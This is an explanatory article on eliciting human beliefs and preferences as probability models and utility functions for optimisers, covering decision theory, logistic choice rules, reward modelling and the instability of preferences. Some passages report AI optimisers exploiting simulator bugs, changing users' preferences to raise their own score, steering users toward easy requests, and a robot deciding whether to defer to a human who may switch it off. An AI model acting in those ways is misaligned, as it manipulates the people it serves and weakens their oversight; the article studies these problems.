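# Eliciting Human Beliefs and Preferences as a Model and a Utility Function

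## What a model and a utility function represent

Eliciting beliefs and preferences means using a set procedure of questions or observations to find out what a person thinks will happen and what they want to happen, in a form that someone else can calculate with. Economists, statisticians, psychologists and AI researchers all do this, mostly under different names. In each case, one party has the beliefs and preferences, and another party, the "optimiser", searches for the best action. The optimiser can be anything that does this search, such as an adviser, a planning program or an AI agent.

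An optimiser needs a model and a utility function from the person it acts for. The model describes how likely each outcome is, given each action. The utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers.

### The expected utility rule

Write $p(x \mid a)$ for the probability that outcome $x$ follows if the person takes action $a$, and $u(x)$ for the utility of $x$. The rule is to choose the action $a$ that maximises

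$$\sum_x p(x \mid a)\,u(x).$$

An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The action to choose is the one with the highest expected utility.

For a person, $p$ represents belief, meaning how confident they are that $x$ would follow from $a$. The mathematics also allows other readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists two, objective chance and the degree of confidence that the evidence warrants. The difference matters when one party acts for another, since an optimiser with a better weather forecast than its client may do better using the client's $u$ and its own $p$.

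The other term, $u$, corresponds to preference. Bentham and Mill took utility to be pleasure or happiness, but when most decision theorists today say that $x$ has more utility than $y$ for a person, they mean only that the person prefers $x$. The preference may be generous or self-sacrificing. Utility also differs from money, because an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper cannot.

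People manage all this without writing anything down, and usually could not write it down if asked. This is a much bigger problem for a program than for a human adviser. Atari games come with a score, but answering email or running a business does not. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes the difficulty partly to users having only an implicit understanding of the objective. A list of approved actions would not be enough, because a good optimiser considers actions that nobody has thought of. Some of these are brilliant, like the move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended, and some exploit a bug in the simulator. The optimiser can distinguish the two only if it has an explicit $u$ that also covers outcomes the person has never seen.

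### The same choice from a belief or from a preference

Suppose a concert organiser has two plans. Plan A is an outdoor concert that pays 100 in clear weather and 0 in a storm. Plan B is an indoor concert that pays 65 either way. The table gives the expected utility of each plan under three descriptions of the organiser.

| Probability of a storm | Utility of an amount of money | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
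|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | the amount itself | 70 | 65 | A |
| 0.4 | the amount itself | 60 | 65 | B |
| 0.3 | its square root | 7 | 8.06 | B |

In the second row, the organiser books the hall because they think a storm is fairly likely. In the third, they have the same belief as in the first, but they prefer a sure 65 to a gamble on 100 because each extra unit of money matters less to them than the one before. If utility equals money, the hall is the better choice when the probability of a storm exceeds 0.35. With square-root utility, that threshold falls to about 0.19.

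Someone who sees only the booking cannot tell the second organiser from the third, but may need to in order to help them. If a reliable forecast now puts the chance of a storm at 0.3, the second organiser should switch to the outdoor plan and the third should stay with the hall.

Economists have disagreed about why people accept gambles whose odds are against them. *Weak Experimental Verification of the Expected Utility Hypothesis* (1971) starts from two rival explanations. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage attributed the behaviour to the shape of people's utility functions, in which each additional dollar is worth more than the last over some range of wealth. Menahem Yaari thought the cause was belief, because gamblers are optimistic about improbable events.

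### What justifies the numbers

The two utility functions in the table rank 0, 65 and 100 in the same order but lead to different plans, so the rule depends on how far apart the outcomes are as well as on their ranking. The standard way to measure those distances uses lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam can be adjusted until the traveller finds it exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. For the concert organiser, a sure 65 is as good as a 0.65 chance of 100 (otherwise 0) if utility equals money, and as good as a chance of about 0.81 with square-root utility.

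This presumes that people judge lotteries by expected utility in the first place. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what has to hold for that to be true. Their theorem has four axioms, all of them about preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
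- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the person faces a lottery that gives B with some probability and otherwise C, against one that gives A with the same probability and otherwise C.

The usual argument for transitivity is that a person who violates it can lose money for nothing. Someone who will swap A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small payment for A ends up where they began, but poorer. Continuity implies that a person who prefers ten dollars to nothing would accept a small enough risk of death to get it. Few people would say they would, but the standard reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence is the most criticized of the three, and people violate it in well-known experiments.

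A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ whose expected value ranks lotteries in the same order as the person does. This function is derived from the person's preferences and summarizes them. The theorem does not require the person to calculate expected utilities.

If $u$ represents a person's preferences, so does $a\,u + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, and no other function does. Utility scales are like Celsius and Fahrenheit, which have different zeros and degrees of different sizes. If Amsterdam has utility 0, Bangkok 3/4 and Cardiff 1, we can rescale them to 1, 4 and 5 without changing any decision. It therefore makes sense to say that one gap between outcomes is twice as large as another, but not that one outcome is "twice as good" as another. Utilities also can't be compared directly between people. Two travellers may give identical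 answers to every lottery question even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad option. Averaging several people's utilities therefore requires a further assumption.

### From known odds to personal probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in a casino, but a concert organiser doesn't have known probabilities to work from. In 1954 Savage proved a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Frank Ramsey had found the essential idea in 1926, but his essay was published only after his death. *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* (Zappia, 2026) describes how economists then overlooked it for about twenty years.

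Savage separated states of the world, which the person cannot control (storm or clear), from outcomes, which the person cares about (the takings). An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to every state, so plan A is the act "100 if clear, 0 if storm". A person's choices between bets can reveal their beliefs. If someone strictly prefers winning a prize when a coin lands heads to winning the same prize when it lands tails, they presumably think heads more likely. This inference requires that the prize be worth the same to them in either state, and that changing its size not change which event they would rather bet on. Savage adopted both conditions as axioms. If a person's preferences satisfy these and several other axioms, those preferences determine exactly one probability for each event and a utility function that is again free only in scale and zero point.

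This is consistent with the concert example, where one choice fitted two different people, because Savage's theorem takes as input a person's preferences over every possible act, including acts nobody could perform, such as one that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. A record of actual choices contains only a tiny part of those preferences, so more than one combination of beliefs and utilities can fit it.

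### Rewards and policies

Many decisions come in sequence, with each one changing the situation for the next. The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use to connect work in economics with work in AI. It has a set of states and a set of actions. A transition model $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function $r(s, a)$ gives the utility credited at that step. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. (Economists also use "policy" for taxes and regulations, which causes some confusion between the two fields.) The best policy maximises the expected value of

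$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

The transition model serves as $p$, and the discounted sum of rewards, applied to a whole course of events, serves as $u$. Chess has an obvious reward function (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw), but there is no obvious formula for teaching a robot to clean a table.

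### How utilities turn into choices

Anyone who wants to work backwards from choices to utilities needs an assumption about how the one produces the other. Strict maximisation will not do, because people given the same options twice sometimes choose differently. The most common assumption is a logistic choice rule. The probability that a person chooses $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\,(u(x) - u(y))/T\right)}.$$

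When $x$ and $y$ are risky actions, their expected utilities replace $u(x)$ and $u(y)$. The number $T$, often called the temperature, sets how much the choices vary. When $T$ is close to zero, the person almost always takes the better option, and when $T$ is very large, they pick each option about half the time. In the first row of the table, plan A leads by 5, so the organiser picks A about 99% of the time at $T = 1$, 73% at $T = 5$, and 52% at $T = 50$. Under this rule, people choose the worse option more often when the two utilities are close. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) counts this among the rule's main attractions but concedes that the rule misses much of how people decide.

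The rule has many names because several fields found it separately. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model. AI researchers call it Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics, and usually write $1/T$ as $\beta$, the "rationality parameter". An older model, by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, uses a curve from the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve. In practice the two models usually give very similar fits (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

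With more than two options, the probability of choosing $x$ is proportional to $\exp(u(x)/T)$. The exponential comes from a short argument that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, and that Pitis (2026) builds on in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. Suppose the odds of choosing $x$ over $y$ depend only on the difference in their utilities, and not on the other options available. The odds of $x$ over $y$, times the odds of $y$ over $z$, must equal the odds of $x$ over $z$. So when two utility differences are added, the corresponding odds must multiply, and the only increasing function that does this is an exponential.

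The "whatever else is on offer" assumption can fail when some options are near-duplicates. Pitis imagines a choice among eleven equally good answers, ten of which paraphrase each other. The rule gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%, though a sensible chooser might see only two real options and give each 50%.

There are also two accounts of what $T$ measures. In one, the person makes mistakes, and a helpful optimiser should look past a choice of the worse option. In the other, which Rawat and Rust describe as standard in economics, the person always chooses what is best for them, but their choices look random because the observer cannot see all their reasons. If those hidden reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the same formula results. Choice data therefore cannot show which account is right, and if the second is, an optimiser that corrects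 "errors" overrides real preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, that many human errors are systematic. People weigh losses more heavily than gains and respond to the wording of a question, and no value of $T$ describes these patterns.

Finally, the value of $T$ is meaningful only relative to the unit of utility. If we express the concert takings in cents, the gap of 5 becomes 500, and a $T$ of 500 makes the same predictions that a $T$ of 5 made before. We can infer only the ratio of the utility gap to $T$ from choices. To call one person "more rational" than another because their fitted $T$ is lower, we therefore need to measure both people's utilities in a common unit. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed number of game tokens as the common unit.

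### Three ways to approximate what a person has in mind

Nobody can observe $p$ and $u$ directly, so every practical method fits an approximation to them, called a surrogate model. These methods fall into three families.

The most direct way to learn someone's beliefs and preferences is to ask. Moscati (2016) recounts the first two experiments to measure the utility of money. In 1948–49, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had nine Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard accept or refuse small bets over about four months. Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel ran the second experiment in 1954. Both teams concluded that utility was measurable. Economists were slower to accept asking about beliefs. They tended to assume what people expected and then infer their preferences from their choices. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argued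 that researchers should ask people for their probabilities outright, because many combinations of preferences and expectations can fit the same choices.

A second family of methods infers preferences, and sometimes beliefs, from what people do. It arose separately in economics and AI. In economics, Daniel McFadden built a statistical theory of single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. In AI, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000 introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust believe the largest published application is at Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and it improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

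The newest family of methods trains a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs or behaviours people would rate higher. A second program then learns a policy that the network rates highly. Leike and colleagues set this out as a research programme in 2018, building on work from earlier in the decade in which people compared pairs of behaviours. An agent can take weeks of real time to learn a single Atari game. A person couldn't rate every action in that time, but a trained network can. The approach also assumes that for many tasks people can judge a result more easily than they can produce it. Researchers most often turn the comparisons into scores using the logistic rule that Zermelo devised for chess players.

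## Whether a person's preferences fit a utility function

Fitting software will return a utility function for almost any set of answers, even contradictory ones, so anyone eliciting preferences must first decide whether the person has a stable ranking. A person may lack one for four common reasons: the question can shape the answer, the person can answer the same question differently on another day, they may be unable to rank some options, and their preferences can change. The remedies differ, so it helps to know which reason applies.

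### Answers that depend on the question

Researchers who study values and attitudes tend to assume that people already have fairly well-defined opinions, and that careful questioning reveals these opinions without changing them. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls this assumption "an article of faith".

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports experiments in which people chose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning, and the other offered a bigger prize. If a single utility function lay behind both tasks, people would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. Instead, they often chose the bet with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize.

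Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had done this. He saw each bet three times in each task.

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible win | 1,600 points (probability 11/36) | 400 points (probability 35/36) |
| Possible loss | 150 points (probability 25/36) | 100 points (probability 1/36) |
| Average result | about 385 points | about 386 points |
| His three bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |
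| Times he chose it | 0 | 3 |

If he would really trade at these prices, someone could sell him bet A for 550 points, swap it for bet B (which he prefers), buy B back for 400, and keep the 150-point difference.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the bet's other features, so the prize dominates the price. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. The student's bids fit this account well, since he priced B at exactly its prize, with no adjustment. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment in *Preference Reversals* and found the same pattern. They also found that people took longer over choices that were part of a reversal.

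Slovic concluded in *The construction of preference*, from two decades of such results, that people often construct their preferences while answering, so an elicitation procedure helps shape them as well as reveal them. When two equally legitimate procedures produce different orderings, it is unclear which ordering, if either, is the person's preference.

One reply is that people construct their answers from more basic values. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people have to derive specific preferences this way because nobody can know what they want in every possible situation. The elicitor may then find that the basic values are stable, but has to help the person derive preferences from them. An easier precaution is to ask for the same ranking in two formats and check whether the answers agree. If they don't, the format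 closer to the decision the optimiser will face is probably the safer guide.

### The same question on another day

Most surveys used to train AI systems on moral judgements ask each question once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time. In one of the six, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one dependent and had waited seven years, but would be able to work longer hours.

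In the larger of the two studies, participants departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14% of the time on the three pairs that divided people most, and 1% of the time or less on the three uncontroversial pairs. Tossing a coin each time would have given a rate of about 40%. Only five of the 52 people analysed never changed their answer to any of the six pairs. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues put the rate for controversial cases at roughly 10 to 18%.

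The best predictor of inconsistency was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues used all of each person's answers to estimate how much priority they gave each patient, and people were least consistent when the two priorities were nearly equal. Carelessness does not explain the inconsistency well. People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, and when a pop-up let them go back and change an answer, they did so less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients does not explain it well either, because one of the uncontroversial pairs differed on all five features and people were 99% consistent on it.

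That is good news for utility functions, because it is what the logistic choice rule predicts for someone with fixed utilities and some randomness in their choices. But there was a less comfortable result. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the predictions. Two models of the same person, from different sessions, agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. Models of two different people agreed on about 73%. As a benchmark, models fitted to a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule agreed on about 89%. The gap between 80% and 89% might mean that people change how they decide, though random errors around a fixed utility function would open up a gap too. (The models of different people also had several sessions of data each, which makes the 73% hard to compare with the 80%.)

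In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version to find out whether people's changing answers reflected moral change or noise. They analysed 404 people who had each completed at least three sessions. On average, these people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some gradually relied on fewer features of the patients, while others continued to use many and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. For the people who were least stable on both measures, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate over later sessions.

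Even then, how to treat the changes depends on why they happen. Someone who comes to rely on fewer features may be tired, in which case their early answers are better evidence of what they want. Or they may have worked out what matters to them, which makes the later answers better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that elicitors cannot distinguish the two cases from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons as well.

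### Options that a person cannot rank

A utility function allows only three relations between two options: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. If they are equal, any improvement to one, however small, should make it the better option.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can either stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. Suppose she can't say which is better, and we then offer her an extra $100 to stay. If the two options had been equal, she should now want to stay. If she still can't say, she has what they call a preferential gap, which violates the axiom of completeness, and giving both options the same utility would misdescribe her preferences.

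A vector of utilities, with one number for each thing she cares about, can describe her correctly. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, set out the two cases side by side. In both, a choice rule takes a set of options $A$ and returns the ones that the person would not reject:

$$C(A) = \{z \in A : \text{no } y \in A \text{ has } u(y) > u(z)\}.$$

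If $u$ is a single number, this returns the option with the highest utility, along with any ties. If $u$ is a vector, "$>$" means at least as good in every component and better in at least one. Suppose staying scores (9, 2) and emigrating scores (2, 9), with freedom first and security second. Neither beats the other. The extra $100 might raise staying to (9, 2.1), which still does not beat (2, 9). The rule does exclude emigrating to a different country that scores (1, 8), because (2, 9) is better in both components. It keeps a compromise at (5, 5), but a stricter rule that Benavoli and colleagues also consider would exclude it, because that rule keeps only the options that score highest in at least one component.

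People may also fail to rank two options because they can't perceive a small difference between them. Benavoli and colleagues model this with a single utility function and a threshold, so that the person rejects an option only if its utility is lower than the other's by more than a set amount. An elicitor can try to tell which explanation applies by increasing the sweetener. A modest increase should be enough to exceed a threshold, whereas in the example above, security would have to rise by seven points before staying beat emigrating outright.

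When a person does not rank some options against each other, the optimiser cannot simply pick the maximum. Benavoli and colleagues study a robot that can carry out a new plan, do nothing, or defer to a human who may switch it off. The robot learns the human's utilities from their past choices. They prove that if the human sometimes errs, a robot that is certain of those utilities never does best by deferring, while an uncertain one may. A similar result holds when the human has a vector of several utilities, as long as one action beats the others. They also expect a robot to defer more often when it must estimate several utilities, because it will be less certain of them, but they have not proved this.

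Some decision theorists think that a rational person would have no gaps in her preferences, because gaps can cost her money. The would-be emigrant might swap "stay with $100" for "emigrate", and then "emigrate" for "stay" without the $100, because she has no preference against either swap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following Elliott Thornley, that she can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up. They also cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people. Their argument seems stronger, and an elicitor who forces a ranking on every pair of options will sometimes record a preference that the person doesn't have.

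### Preferences that change, sometimes because of the optimiser

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence that preferences change for many reasons. Hunger changes how impatient people are. People plan to wait for a larger reward and then take the smaller one once it is available. After a difficult choice, they tend to value the option they chose more than they did before. Kanwal and Tran also separate preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values, and these layers can conflict.

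If hunger changes a person's preferences, an elicitor can ask again after they have eaten. Changes that the optimiser itself causes are much harder to handle. Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed a framework for this case, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a fixed reward function. In the dynamic-reward version, as Kanwal and Tran describe it, the state includes the person's current preferences $\theta$, so an action can change what the person wants as well as the world around them. The transition model becomes $p(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$.

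Suppose that an app can show someone long articles or short clips for ten days. At first they value a day of articles at 10 and a day of clips at 2. A single day of clips changes their taste, after which they value clips at 12 and articles at 3. The total value of each feed then depends on whose preferences we use:

| Feed | Preferences at the start | Preferences on each day | Preferences at the end |
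|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clips | 20 | 110 | 120 |

An optimiser scored by the person's daily or final preferences does best by changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues showed that existing methods implicitly choose which preferences to count. Recommender systems favour immediate preferences, methods that learn from demonstrations favour early ones, and training on human feedback favours later ones. They also considered a cautious standard, under which a policy must do at least as well as inaction according to every set of preferences. If the person would value a day without the app at 4 under either taste, both feeds fail, because articles score below 4 by the later taste and clips score below 4 by the earlier one. Inaction always passes, so in practice the standard would often mean doing nothing.

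Kanwal and Tran think that influence is unavoidable and that designers should set limits on it. They propose five. A system should not set a person's layers of preference against each other, lead them somewhere they later regret, shift their preferences too far or too fast, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. The limit on shifting preferences is the easiest to write down. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance at time $t$ between the preferences we expect under the system's policy and those we expect under a baseline policy. Then the system must satisfy

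$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t,$$

where $B$ caps the total influence and $\delta_{\max}$ caps the influence at any one step.

Much of the difficulty is in choosing the baseline. "No intervention" is a sensible comparison for a news feed but a poor one for a tutor, whose job is to change people, or for someone with an addiction. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline, the distance measure or either cap, and they report no experiment with the scheme. The evidence that platforms influence people is firmer. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users in which changes to the feed shifted the emotions people expressed, and a randomised trial before the 2018 US election in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. These studies measured emotions and attitudes, though, which are not quite preferences.

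### The case against starting from preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these difficulties all arise because people derive their preferences from values and reasons. A preference shows only that a person ranks one option above another. Two people may prefer the same film, one because it is beautiful and the other because it is short. An optimiser that has only their matching answers lacks the information to choose what to offer each of them next.

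They propose to model a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs those standards against each other as far as they can, and then decides. In the kidney example, the standards might be the years of life gained and fairness to those who have waited longest. Someone whose answer changes from Monday to Tuesday may have the same values but have weighed them differently. A utility function fitted to the answers would not separate the first two stages.

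They grant that a utility function is useful because it is compact, whereas a full list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and would be little help in new situations. Within a narrow task, people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other, so a utility function for that task can work well. But they object to using one for a general-purpose assistant. If such an assistant earns reward for following instructions, and adds this up across everything its user might ask, it has a reason to steer the user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. They suggest giving the assistant a preferential gap of its own, so that it ranks outcomes within a given series of requests but never ranks one series against another. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

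For broad systems, they would make the target the standards of a role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than the user's preferences. The people affected would negotiate those standards. This would still require elicitation, because someone has to ask people what a good assistant would do, and their answers may be no steadier than their answers about kidneys.

### Armstrong's proposal to build one utility function anyway

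Stuart Armstrong agrees that human preferences are contradictory, changeable and incomplete, but proposes to construct a utility function from them anyway. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the inferring, and its designers supply the assumptions and the method for combining what it infers. The assumptions are needed because Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone cannot establish what an imperfectly rational person prefers.

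The method goes roughly as follows.

1. Find the person's partial preferences. Each compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, and has a weight for how strongly the person feels.
2. Obtain these with short hypothetical questions, because a long scenario could create the preference that it was meant to find. Give less weight to answers about extreme situations.
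3. Group similar preferences together and extend each group to situations that the person has not considered.
4. Put the groups on a common scale and add them up, so that conflicts end in a compromise.
5. Adjust the weights using the person's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. They may also have views on how the synthesis itself should work.
6. Check the result for disasters before anything optimises it.

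Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* works through this for an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs. Some invented weights show how adding up the preferences handles a conflict. Suppose the robot prefers a red cube in the correct bin to one on the floor by 1, and one on the floor to one in the wrong bin by 1. Asked directly, it prefers the correct bin to the wrong bin by 3. The first two answers imply a gap of 2 between the bins, so the three cannot all be right. A least-squares fit gives the correct bin 1.33, the floor 0 and the wrong bin −1.33, a gap of 2.67.

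The same model shows how the procedure handles incomparable options. The robot has no view on whether a blue egg is better on the conveyor belt or on the floor. The procedure requires a comparison, so it gives both groups of positions the same average utility. As a result, some places on the belt get a positive utility, although the robot dislikes each step of an egg's movement along it. Armstrong acknowledges that these values look wrong. They disappear later in his example, but only because the robot also has a preference that nothing except the bins should matter.

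Armstrong wants a single utility function mainly for stability. He expects advanced AI to be able to modify itself, and thinks utility functions survive this better than other kinds of preference. Human preferences will probably settle into some fixed form eventually, and he would rather choose a stable form deliberately than let them drift into one. A utility function is also easier to move from one agent or situation to another. It only has to be adequate, since he doubts that a person has a true utility function to discover. Even a rough version should let a capable AI predict, for example, that people would hate a world in which it had ended all human contact to spare them occasional pain.

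One reader objected that he values conscious experience but has no idea which physical systems have it, so no standard machine-learning method could extend his preference to all possible worlds. Armstrong agreed that current methods could not do this, and assigned the problem to an earlier stage, where the AI works out what a person's concepts refer to. Another reader worried that people make systematic errors in surveys without noticing, such as using a scale inconsistently when values differ by several orders of magnitude. Armstrong says that people might reject any utility function a machine presents as theirs, simply because a machine presented it. The method also contains many arbitrary decisions. He hopes they will not matter much, but the example of the blue eggs suggests that some will.

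### What each side would have an elicitor do

A hospital might want software to help it rank kidney patients according to its staff's values. Under Armstrong's approach, the elicitor would give each person many short comparisons, word each one several ways, and record both their choices and how strongly they felt. If someone's answers changed from day to day, the elicitor would average them, perhaps giving less weight to the answers that varied most. The elicitor would also ask how each person would like to decide (for example, whether past drinking should count at all) and adjust the weights to match. The result would be one function per person, with a value for every possible pair of patients.

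An elicitor who followed Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would start from the standards a fair allocation should meet and ask people to explain their choices. They might still fit a utility function, since the task is narrow and the staff have to make the trade-off somehow. But they would let people answer "I can't say" and would leave those comparisons unranked, so that the software would refer such cases to the staff. They would not use the function for anything beyond kidney allocation.

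## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from preferences

Suppose a person has a complete and stable ranking of actions, and an elicitor knows all of it. Savage's theorem then gives one probability for every event, but only on the assumption that money, or any other outcome, is worth the same to the person in every state of the world. No choice can test that assumption. If an outcome's value can vary from state to state, choices reveal only the product of probability and utility in each state.

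### Two readings of the same farmer

We watch a farmer choose between bets on whether their harvest will be good or fail. The farmer ranks bets by their total payment across the two outcomes, so they don't mind whether a payment of 10 comes with a good harvest or a failed one. At least two descriptions of the farmer fit this behaviour.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer's probabilities (good, failed) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
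| Utility of one unit of money (good, failed) | 1, 1 | 0.625, 2.5 |
| Probability times utility (good, failed) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Bet A: 10 if the harvest is good | 5 | 5 |
| Bet B: 8 if the harvest fails | 4 | 4 |
| Bet A with accurate probabilities (0.6, 0.4) | 6 | 3.75 |
| Bet B with accurate probabilities (0.6, 0.4) | 3.2 | 8 |

In reading 1, the farmer thinks the two harvests are equally likely and values money the same after either. In reading 2, the farmer is fairly confident of a good harvest but values money four times as much after a failed one. For each harvest, the probability multiplied by the value of money is the same in both readings, so the farmer would make the same choice on every possible bet under either reading.

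An optimiser with an accurate forecast now replaces the farmer's probabilities with 0.6 and 0.4 and keeps their utilities. It recommends bet A under reading 1 and bet B, by a wide margin, under reading 2. The forecast probability of a good harvest is higher than the farmer's probability under reading 1 and lower than it under reading 2, so the forecast corrects the farmer's beliefs in opposite directions under the two readings.

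More bets would not help. Take any probabilities $q$ that give every state some chance. Then

$$p(s)\,u_s(x) = q(s)\cdot\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u_s(x)\right],$$

where $u_s(x)$ is the utility of outcome $x$ in state $s$. If we move the ratio $p(s)/q(s)$ into the utilities, we can attribute the beliefs $q$ to the farmer without changing the expected utility of a single act.

### The convention behind Savage's theorem

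Savage's axioms exclude some kinds of state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, distinguishes these kinds using a case from Robert Aumann's letter to Savage, in which a man's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version the man is a surgeon, whose bets on the operation should reveal his expert opinion of her chances. Whether they do depends on how he would value money if she died.

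Perhaps he would become more cautious, so that a sum $x$ would have utility $\sqrt{x}$ after her death and $x$ otherwise. Suppose he thinks the operation has an even chance of failing, and he can bet either on failure or on another event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if the operation succeeds. If the prize is 100, he prefers the second bet, which has an expected utility of 10 against 5. If the prize is 9, he prefers to bet on failure (1.5 against 0.9). This breaks Savage's rule that the size of the prize must not change which event a person would rather bet on, so an elicitor could notice the problem.

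In other cases, his bets give no sign that anything is wrong. If he would enjoy each unit of money half as much after a failed operation, his bets satisfy every axiom, but using Savage's method we would infer that he gives the operation a two-thirds chance of success when he gives it a half. If failure would devastate him so much that money meant nothing to him, we would conclude that he thinks failure is impossible. Similarly, if a political expert dreads one candidate so much that money would mean nothing to her if that candidate won, her bets would mislead us about who is going to win.

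Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the probabilities inferred from bets can depend on the currency of the bets. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a version of their example. Suppose a pound is worth one dollar in state 1 and two dollars in state 2. Someone who is indifferent between winning a dollar in either state appears to think the states equally likely. But they value a pound in state 2 twice as much as a pound in state 1, so their bets in pounds suggest probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Both sets of bets satisfy Savage's axioms. Each set yields a single probability only if we assume that its currency has the same utility in both states, and the two assumptions cannot both be true.

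Savage replied to Aumann by describing the outcomes more fully, for instance as "\$50 and the operation has failed". The theorem then requires preferences over self-contradictory acts, such as one that yields "\$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails. Savage conceded that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

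Many purposes don't require separating beliefs from preferences. Some decision theorists propose estimating only the products of probability and utility, which are enough to predict which bets a person will take. This works for an optimiser that always keeps the person's own beliefs, but not for one that plans to replace them with a forecast.

### Repairs and the data they need

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking about hypothetical lotteries that specify the probability of each state as well as the payments. We could ask the farmer to imagine that good and failed harvests are equally likely, and then to choose between bets A and B. Under reading 1, the farmer would choose A (5 against 4), and under reading 2, B (10 against about 3). Because the question supplies the probabilities, the answer depends only on utility. We can then divide the utilities out of the products to recover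 the farmer's real beliefs.

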